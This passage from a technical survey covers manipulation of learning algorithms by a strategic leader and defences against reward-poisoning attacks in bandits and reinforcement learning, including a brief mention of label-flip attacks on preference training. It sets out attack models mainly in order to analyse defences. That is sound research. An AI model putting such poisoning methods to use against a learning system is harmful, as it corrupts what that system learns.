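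### Why the leader can't beat V

Deng and colleagues proved this limit. Hartline's version also shows how the leader's possible gain depends on the learner's swap regret.

For each follower action b, let w_b be the fraction of rounds in which the follower played b, x_b the leader's average mix of actions in those rounds, and ρ_b the extra payoff per round that the follower would have earned in those rounds by playing the best substitute for b. The follower's average swap regret S is the sum of w_b ρ_b over all b.

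If ρ_b is zero, b is a best response to x_b. The leader could have committed to x_b and received b in reply, so by the definition of V it earned at most V per round in those rounds. If ρ_b is small, b is nearly a best response, and the leader earned at most V + Cρ_b, where C is a constant that depends on the game. Over the whole game, then,

leader's average payoff ≤ Σ_b w_b (V + Cρ_b) = V + C × S.

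In the small game with rows Up and Down, V is 3.5. Suppose that in the rounds when the follower plays Right, it earns on average ρ less than it would have earned from Left. The leader then played Up in (1 + ρ)/2 of those rounds and earned an average of 3.5 + ρ/2 per round. The leader never earns more than 2 when the follower plays Left, so C is 1/2.

The argument fails for ordinary regret because ordinary regret pools all the rounds. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the learner's wins with Scissors offset its losses with Paper.

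Low ordinary regret is still enough in the two other safe cases described earlier, constant-sum games and learners with only two actions. A two-action learner's swap regret is at most twice its ordinary regret. With exponential weights and 10,000 rounds, average swap regret is at most about 0.033, so the leader can earn no more than about 3.517 per round in the small game under any plan.

### Building such a learner

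Hartline describes a method by Blum and Mansour that turns any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one. The learner runs one copy of the algorithm for each of its actions, and each copy recommends a mix of actions. Suppose the copy for Left recommends Left 70% of the time, and the copy for Right recommends Left 20% of the time. The learner then plays Left with probability 0.4, because

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4.

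With these odds, playing Left 40% of the time is the same as following the Left copy 40% of the time and the Right copy 60% of the time. After the round, the learner gives each copy the payoffs of both actions, multiplied by 0.4 for the Left copy and 0.6 for the Right copy. The Left copy's ordinary regret measures what the learner would have gained by replacing Left, and the learner's swap regret is no larger than the copies' regrets combined.

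The extra protection makes learning somewhat slower. With k actions, T rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, a refined version of the method has average swap regret of at most 2√(k ln k / T). For three actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.036, compared with 0.021 for the ordinary regret of exponential weights.

The plan fails in the two-by-three game because the records are separate. When the learner moves from Left to Right, the copy for Right holds few old payoffs, so new ones soon outweigh them and show that Mid is better.

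A learner can also get low swap regret by forecasting the leader's next move and playing the best response to the forecast. The forecasts have to be calibrated, meaning that when they give Up a 30% chance, the leader plays Up about 30% of the time. Fikioris and colleagues note that low swap regret alone gives a learner both good performance and protection from manipulation. They also show that a learner can still be non-manipulable when players have limited budgets, even though low swap regret is then unattainable.

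The leader's advantage can take a long time to disappear if C is large. Hartline gives this game, with the leader's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 0, ε |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

V is 0 because the follower answers Up with Right. Answering with Left instead lowers its payoff by only ε, so C is 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, the refined bound still allows the leader to average about 0.24 after a million rounds.

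### Learning rules as menus

*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) describes a learning rule by the outcomes it makes available to the leader. An outcome is a table of how often each pair of actions occurs in the long run, which is enough to calculate both players' average payoffs. The rule's menu contains every outcome a leader can bring about and all averages of those outcomes.

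Two rules can play each action equally often and still have different menus. In matching pennies, a learner that tosses a fair coin every round holds the leader to 1/2 per round. One that alternates between Heads and Tails also plays each half the time, but the leader can win every round.

The leader may play the same lottery x in every round, so a menu must contain, for each x, an outcome in which the leader plays x and the learner answers with some fixed mix. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that any closed convex set of outcomes that meets this condition is the menu of some learning rule.

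All no-swap-regret learners have the same menu, provided that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. This menu consists of the outcomes in which the leader plays a fixed lottery and the learner plays a best response, plus averages of these outcomes. An average can't give the leader a higher payoff than the best outcome in it, so the leader can always do as well with a single lottery and can't get more than V.

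Every other no-regret learner has a larger menu that contains this one. For each extra outcome, some leader would prefer it to everything on the smaller menu. Suppose the leader in the rock-paper-scissors example gets 9 when it plays Scissors against Paper, 7 when it plays Paper against Scissors, and 0 otherwise. If it commits to Paper, the learner answers with Scissors and the leader gets 7. To make Paper the learner's best response, the leader has to play Rock at least 2/9 of the time. It can then play Scissors at most 7/9 of the time, which again earns it at most 7. V is therefore 7, but the alternating play earns the leader 8.

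A learner could allow this and still have no regret. For example, it could keep alternating as long as the leader does, and switch to exponential weights if the leader stops. It would average 0, compared with 1 if the leader had committed to Paper. So among no-regret rules, only those with no swap regret are non-manipulable.

Low swap regret is not enough in games where the learner has private information or makes several moves in a row. The tutorial chapter *Profile Swap Regret, Manipulability, and Response-Based Approachability* explains a measure that works there. It divides the average record of play into parts, adds up the learner's shortfall from a best response in each part, and takes the smallest sum that any division gives. If this sum goes to zero, no changing plan can beat V in the long run. The chapter gives an efficient algorithm that brings this sum to zero. *Swap Regret and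 Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) shows that for any rule that fails this condition, there is a leader against whom the learner would do strictly better with a rule that meets it.

### Several learners can be safe alone but not together

*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that the protection can fail when a leader faces several no-swap-regret learners at once. In its example, the leader and two learners each choose 0 or 1. Each learner earns 1 if it matches the leader, and the leader earns 1 if the learners choose different numbers.

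Both learners use the Blum–Mansour method with exponential weights. They see the same moves by the leader and have the same payoffs, so they always choose 1 with the same probability p, but each makes its own random draw. They differ with probability

2p(1 − p) = 1/2 − 2(p − 1/2)²,

which is highest when p is 1/2. The leader therefore wants to keep both learners undecided.

If the leader alternates between 0 and 1, the counts of the two numbers never differ by more than one. The learners stay close to p = 1/2, and the leader averages almost exactly 1/2. If the leader tosses a fair coin every round, the counts differ by chance, typically by about √t after t rounds. Both learners then lean towards the more frequent number and agree more often. At p = 0.6, for example, they differ in 48% of rounds. A biased coin makes the difference in counts even larger.

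The proof guarantees that alternating earns the leader at least about 0.00001 more per round than any fixed lottery, but the actual difference is larger. With the paper's learning rate of 1/√T, a fair coin earns the leader about 0.484 per round, about 0.016 less than alternating.

Even so, the alternating leader earns much less than V, which is 1 here. Against a fair coin, the learners are indifferent between 0 and 1, and the definition of V assumes that they then choose different numbers. The leader manipulates the learners here only in the sense that it earns more by changing its play than it would with any fixed play against the same two algorithms.

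Collina and colleagues also construct learning rules that leave the leader nothing to gain from changing course in any finite game. The rules steer play towards outcomes in which the leader uses a fixed lottery over its actions and the learners play a Nash equilibrium of the game that the lottery creates, or towards averages of such outcomes. In each round, every learner computes a Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game and plays its part of it. In the auxiliary game, the learners keep their own payoffs, while an imaginary leader earns more by pushing play further from the target outcomes. After T rounds, average play is within √(2/T) of the target set, or about 0.014 after 10,000 rounds. A final modification lets the leader reach any target outcome with fixed play.

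The learners don't need to share secret random numbers, but they must know one another's payoffs and agree on which equilibrium to compute. Collina and colleagues add a test to detect when a learner departs from the agreement. A learner that detects a departure switches to the Blum–Mansour method, which keeps that learner's swap regret low but does not preserve the joint protection.

Joint protection doesn't necessarily reduce the leader's payoff. In the matching example, the new rules let the leader earn the full 1 per round with a fair coin, twice what it earned by alternating, while each learner still averages 1/2. Collina and colleagues defend the rules on grounds of simplicity. Sellers on an online marketplace, for example, may not know how its owner makes money, and they can deal more easily with an owner that has no reason to keep changing its strategy.

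Having to compute Nash equilibria is a serious obstacle, and Collina and colleagues prove that it is unavoidable in general. In their proof, two learners play an arbitrary two-player game, with payoffs that don't depend on the leader. The leader sees the learners' current probabilities and can bet on any switch by either learner, earning whatever that learner would gain from it. In matching pennies, suppose one learner plays Heads 60% of the time and the other, who wants to match, plays Heads half the time. The leader then earns 0.1 on average by betting on the second learner switching to Heads.

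A fixed bet earns nothing in the long run if the learners have no regret, so jointly non-manipulable learners must also keep the earnings from changing bets to about zero. They can do this only by playing close to a Nash equilibrium in most rounds. Anyone could therefore find an approximate equilibrium by running the learners on a game. Theorists believe no efficient algorithm, even a randomised one, can do this for every two-player game. If they are right, no efficient learning rules can give both joint protection and low regret in every game. Efficient rules may still exist for particular kinds of game, such as single-item auctions.

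### What non-manipulability does not promise

A non-manipulable learner can still do badly, because the leader keeps the advantage of commitment. In the small game, the follower gets 1 at the Nash equilibrium, Up/Left, but only 1/2 when the leader commits to its best lottery. No-regret followers can't average less than 1/2 there. In general, no learning rule has a better worst case than a no-regret learner. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that all no-regret learners have the same worst case, which is the payoff the learner could guarantee itself against a leader whose only aim was to hurt it.

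Low swap regret may also be the wrong goal for a player who could lead. If both players in the small game use no-swap-regret rules, they settle on Up/Left and the row player gets 2. The row player would get about 3.49 by playing Up 49% of the time instead. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli prove in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* that in almost any game without a pure Nash equilibrium, at least one of two no-swap-regret learners could gain by switching to its Stackelberg strategy. Matching pennies is an exception, because commitment doesn't help in a zero-sum game. They also find games in which a player facing a no-swap-regret learner never does worse, and sometimes does better, by using an ordinary no-regret rule instead of a no-swap-regret one.

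Arunachaleswaran and colleagues therefore ask more modestly whether another rule beats a given one, by doing at least as well against every possible leader and clearly better against some. No rule beats a no-swap-regret rule in this sense. In some games, another rule does beat exponential weights and similar rules, but it often isn't a no-swap-regret rule. Extra outcomes on the menu can help the learner, as they did for the worker who earned more under a free-fall contract.

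They suggest that a learner start with the no-swap-regret menu and add outcomes it expects to benefit from. This requires some idea of what the leader wants. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, study a learner who knows only how likely various leader payoffs are, and show how to construct a rule whose average payoff is close to the best possible. Such a rule is designed to maximise the learner's own payoff, so it may let the leader gain by changing course.

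All these guarantees are about the payoffs that the learner records, so they give no protection against a leader who falsifies its rewards.

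## How can a learner defend itself when its rewards are falsified?

The one-state example shows how much reward a learner can lose while its recorded regret stays low. Action A's true reward is 1.0 and action B's is 0.4, but the attacker records A's reward as 0.3. Suppose the learner plays A 100 times and B 9,900 times over 10,000 rounds.

| | By recorded rewards | By true rewards |
|---|---|---|
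| Learner's total | 3,990 | 4,060 |
| Best single action's total | 4,000 (B) | 10,000 (A) |
| Regret per round | 0.001 | 0.594 |

Recorded swap regret is also 0.001 per round, because replacing the 100 uses of A with B is the only swap that raises the recorded reward. To do better, the learner has to assume something about the attacker or find some rewards it can trust.

### Planning for the worst original rewards

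Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker forces its target policy π† by a margin ε while changing the rewards as little as possible, measured by the sum of squared changes. The learner knows the transitions and receives the poisoned rewards R̂. It then solves

maximise over π [ min over R of ρ(π, R) ]
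subject to R̂ = Attack(R, π†, ε).

Here ρ(π, R) is the score of policy π under rewards R, and R ranges over all original rewards that this attacker would have turned into R̂. The learner can work out π† because π† is the best policy under R̂.

In the one-state example with a margin of 0.1, the cheapest attack moves both rewards by 0.35, to 0.65 for A and 0.75 for B. Such an attack always moves the two rewards by equal amounts, so the learner can infer that A originally paid 0.65 + x and B paid 0.75 − x, for some x of at least 0. If it plays A with probability q, its true average reward is

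0.75 − 0.1q + x(2q − 1).

When q is below 1/2, a large x can make this arbitrarily low. When q is 1/2 or more, the worst case is x = 0, so the best choice is q = 1/2. The learner then chooses between A and B by tossing a coin and averages 0.70 whatever the value of x. Without the defence it would play B and get 0.40, so the defence halves its loss relative to always playing A, from 0.60 to 0.30.

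In a larger MDP, the learner looks for policies that differ from the target in one state and have a recorded score exactly ε lower, because the attack that changes the rewards least leaves gaps of exactly that size. Each such policy adds a linear condition like q ≥ 1/2. Among the policies that meet all these conditions, the learner picks the one with the highest recorded score. Banihashem and colleagues prove that this policy's true score is at least as high as its recorded score.

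That guarantee limits the learner's loss when actions have little effect on which states come next, but it doesn't ensure that the defended policy beats the target policy. When actions have a large effect, there can be original rewards under which the learner would have done better by following the attacker's target.

The learner usually has to guess an upper limit on the margin. If the limit is high enough and an attack took place, the learner can calculate the actual margin from the recorded rewards. If the limit is too low, say 0.05 in the example, the learner treats B's lead of 0.1 as genuine and has no protection. A high limit lowers the learner's reward when nobody has attacked. If the true rewards are 0.65 and 0.75, a learner with a limit of 0.2 still tosses a coin and loses an average of 0.05 per round.

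An attacker who knows that the limit is 0.2 can use a margin of 0.21, which raises the total change only from 0.7 to 0.81. Banihashem and colleagues leave this strategic choice of margin for future work. The guarantee also fails if the attacker changes the rewards more than it needs to. Recording 2.0 for A and 2.1 for B would lead the learner to expect at least 2.05 from a coin toss between them that really earns 0.70.

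In a test with four states, the undefended learner scored −0.42 on the true rewards, the defended learner 0.03 and the best policy 0.34. (The paper's caption swaps the target policy's true and poisoned scores.) The defence also helped in environments with nine and 18 states, as long as the assumed limit was at least the true margin. Random noise added after the attack made the defence less effective by blurring the exact gaps it looks for.

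### Tolerating a limited amount of corruption

Another approach assumes a limit C on the total amount of falsification, but nothing about the attacker's aim. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) gives the example of bots that search to trigger a competitor's advertisement and then don't click on it. Some standard bandit algorithms permanently discard an action once its average reward looks clearly worse than another's, so a few false records at the start can eliminate the best action.

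If the learner knows C, it can add the worst-case error to its usual allowance for noise. After N plays of an action, false records can have shifted the action's average recorded reward by at most C/N. With C = 100, that is 0.5 after 200 plays and 0.05 after 2,000. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) adds a similar term to the exploration bonus in MDPs. In both cases, assuming a large C slows learning even if there is no attack.

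Lykouris and colleagues also handle an unknown C. Their learner runs several copies of an elimination algorithm and picks one at random each round, choosing the slower copies less often. A copy used in 1% of rounds receives about 1% of the corruption, or about 1 if C is 100. When a slow copy eliminates an action, the faster copies drop it too. The regret bound grows linearly with C, and without corruption it is about log T times that of UCB.

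*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) reduced the extra regret to about KC for K actions. Its method works in phases whose lengths depend on the recorded rewards, so an attacker can prolong a phase and make the learner try bad actions more often. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) reduced the extra regret to about C by fixing the phase lengths in advance.

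These methods assume that the attacker commits to its edits before the learner draws an action. The bandit attackers described earlier see the action first, so they are much harder to resist. Wang and colleagues give bounds for that case.

| When the attacker chooses its edits | Does the learner know C? | Extra regret | With 10 actions and C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | No | C | 100 |
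| After the action | Yes | KC | 1,000 |
| After the action | No | KC² | 100,000 |

The table omits constants and logarithms. In the first row, C counts the largest edit to any action in each round, and in the other rows it counts only the edits the learner receives.

The factor K arises because an attacker who sees the learner's action can make the best action look ordinary until its changes to the rewards add up to C. A learner who doesn't know which action is best may therefore have to try all K actions about C times each.

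Not knowing C puts a learner at a disadvantage because of a more general limit. Wang and colleagues show that if an algorithm has regret R without an attack, an attacker with a budget of order R can make its regret grow in proportion to T. A learner with regret of √T is therefore vulnerable to a budget of about 1,000 over a million rounds. A learner that knows C can choose to learn more slowly to withstand a larger attack.

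Attackers who see the learner's action are a further problem when the true rewards also change over time. Algorithms for that setting usually divide each reward by the probability of the action, to make up for rarely seeing some actions. If the learner plays an action 1% of the time, a false reward of 1 shifts its estimate by 100, so the attacker can wait for rounds when the learner plays that action. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) limits this effect for actions described by d features. Its algorithm has regret of about d√T + dC, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

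With ten features, a million rounds and C = 100, the bound is about 11,000, while the best earlier bound is about 33,000. The learner has to know C, and for general sets of actions the method needs a list that grows exponentially with d. Di and Gu leave open whether an efficient algorithm can match this bound.

*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) gives a learner for small MDPs with regret of about √T + C over T episodes, even if the attacker alters both rewards and transitions. The learner doesn't know C, the total corruption, so it runs several algorithms that each assume a different value and compares their results to decide which to rely on. The guarantee assumes that the attacker chooses its edits for each episode using only what happened in earlier ones.

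Such bounds are of little use if the attacker can alter the same state in every episode, because C then grows as fast as T. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) studies environments where an attacker fully controls the transitions at a few fixed steps. If those steps are consecutive, each extra one multiplies the regret bound by about √(SA), or 4.5 with S = 10 states and A = 2 actions. The method protects against tampered transitions but not falsified rewards, because it treats the recorded losses as real.

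*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) also lets total corruption grow with time, but it does so by assuming that each reward has a fixed chance of being false. The attacker chooses the false value but not when it appears.

### Larger problems and preference data

Most of these results are theorems or tests on small examples. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a defence on the Atari games Freeway and Breakout and on the simulated robot Half Cheetah. The defence adds random noise during training so that a few altered records can't change the learned policy much. It then calculates a minimum for the policy's expected reward when a given number of records are altered.

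The noise lowers performance even without an attack. In Half Cheetah, the average reward fell from 96.47 with ordinary training to 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4 at three increasing noise levels, a loss of about 6% to 14%. For the same guaranteed reward, the defence tolerates about ten times as many altered steps as altered trajectories. A trajectory has about 1,000 steps, so the guarantee covers roughly 100 times as much altered data if the changes are confined to a few trajectories.

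Researchers have also begun to work on defences for models trained from human preferences. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who flips preference labels, as in the attacks on DPO described earlier.

### Checking some of the rewards

If the attacker can falsify every reward, no algorithm that relies on recorded rewards alone can keep its regret low. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) therefore lets the learner pay to see some true rewards, through an audit or a secure connection.

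Their simplest method checks every reward while the learner explores. Once the learner is confident that it has found the best action, it plays that action for the rest of the game and ignores the recorded rewards, so later falsification has no effect. For two actions whose average rewards differ by Δ, a game of T rounds requires on the order of (log T)/Δ² checks. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 38 checks in a million rounds when Δ is 0.6, and about 1,400 when Δ is 0.1. The learner's regret is of order log T, the same order as without an attack. However, once the learner ignores its rewards, it can't notice a genuine change in the environment.

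Rangi and colleagues prove that the learner can't restore logarithmic regret with far fewer than log T checks. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the attacker likewise needs edits totalling at least about log T to defeat UCB, because in a long enough game UCB tries every action at least about log(t/2) times in the first t rounds, whatever rewards it sees.

A fixed budget of B checks gives weaker protection. If the attacker can falsify every unchecked reward, the learner's worst-case regret over T rounds with K actions is at least of order T√(K/B). With ten actions and 1,000 checks, this is about 0.1 per round, because 100 checks of each action can't reliably reveal differences of that size. Halving this bound takes four times as many checks.

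Checks are more useful when the attacker also has a limited budget and must choose its edits before seeing the action. Ignoring logarithms and the number of actions, the learner's extra regret is then at most about the smaller of C and T/√B, where C is the attacker's budget, T is the number of rounds and B is the number of checks. With 10,000 checks in a million rounds, an attacker with a budget of 200,000 can do little more harm than one with a budget of 10,000. Rangi and colleagues leave the extension to reinforcement learning for future work.

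### Committing before the attacker

A learner trained against known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones, as the simulated runner was when researchers trained a second adversary. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) instead have the victim commit to a policy that does best when the attacker responds optimally. This makes the victim the leader and the attacker the follower. At each step, the attacker may change the state or the victim's observation, action or reward, within limits the victim knows.

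Once the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP, as it does when it attacks a finished agent. McMahan and colleagues build this MDP by dividing each step into four moves, one for each thing the attacker can change. The attacker's state records what has happened so far in the step, and its actions are the changes it is allowed to make. The attacker knows how likely the victim is to take each action after seeing a given observation. If there are finitely many possible rewards, the attacker can find its best attack in polynomial time.

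The victim then solves a Stackelberg problem:

maximise over π [ min over ν in BR(π) of V₁(π, ν) ]

where ν is an attack, BR(π) is the set of best attacks on policy π, and V₁ is the victim's expected return. The minimum breaks ties against the victim.

If the attacker can't falsify observations and the game has a fixed number of steps, the victim can find its best defence by working backwards from the last step. For each state, it calculates the attacker's best reply to each action, then chooses the action that leaves it best off after that reply. It doesn't need to randomise because the attacker sees its action before replying.

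False observations make the problem much harder. Suppose the attacker can make the market look like the depot to the delivery robot. When the robot sees what looks like the depot, it has to choose one action that works acceptably in both places. Its best choice may also depend on everything it has seen before. Even against a single known attack, the victim faces a partially observable MDP, in which it can't be sure of the true state. Finding a nearly optimal policy that uses only the current observation is NP-hard.

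McMahan and colleagues tested their method on a 10×10 grid, where the victim had 20 steps to reach a goal while avoiding lava. The attacker could act only in two corner regions. The original route earned a reward of 3 without an attack, but 0 when the attacker changed the victim's position, −100 when it changed what the victim saw, and −160 when it changed the victim's actions. The defended policy went between the two regions and still earned 3. This case was easy because the safe route was as short as the original one.

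The method is less useful to a learner whose rewards are falsified. In the model, the altered reward is the victim's actual payoff, so a real loss is treated the same as a falsely reported one. The victim also needs to know the environment or learn a defence by playing repeatedly against the attacker, but a victim that knew the true rewards could ignore the false ones.

McMahan and colleagues fairly criticise the defence of Banihashem and colleagues for assuming that the learner knows the attacker's method. They also write that the defence can't be computed efficiently, but a learner that knows the transitions only has to solve a linear program.

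### Choosing a defence

| Defence | Main assumption | Cost if nobody attacks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for the worst original rewards | The attack was as small as possible, and its margin is below a known limit | None if the best policy leads by more than the limit, otherwise some lost reward | Tests with up to 18 states |
| Tolerate corruption | Total corruption is well below T | Slower learning, especially with a high assumed limit | Proofs for bandits and small MDPs |
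| Add noise during training | The attacker alters few records | About 6% to 14% of reward in Half Cheetah | Tests on Atari and a simulated robot |
| Check some rewards | A trusted source exists | About log T checks | Proofs for bandits |
| Commit before the attacker | The victim knows what the attacker can change | Any reward given up to avoid exposed states | Test on a 10×10 grid |

A learner with access to a trusted source could also use it to improve the other defences. In the one-state example, the learner that plans for the worst tosses a coin because it doesn't know x. If rewards aren't noisy, it can work out x from one check. If the check shows that A's true reward is 1.0 instead of the recorded 0.65, then x is 0.35 and B's true reward is 0.40. The learner can then play A every time and get 1.0 instead of 0.70 on average.
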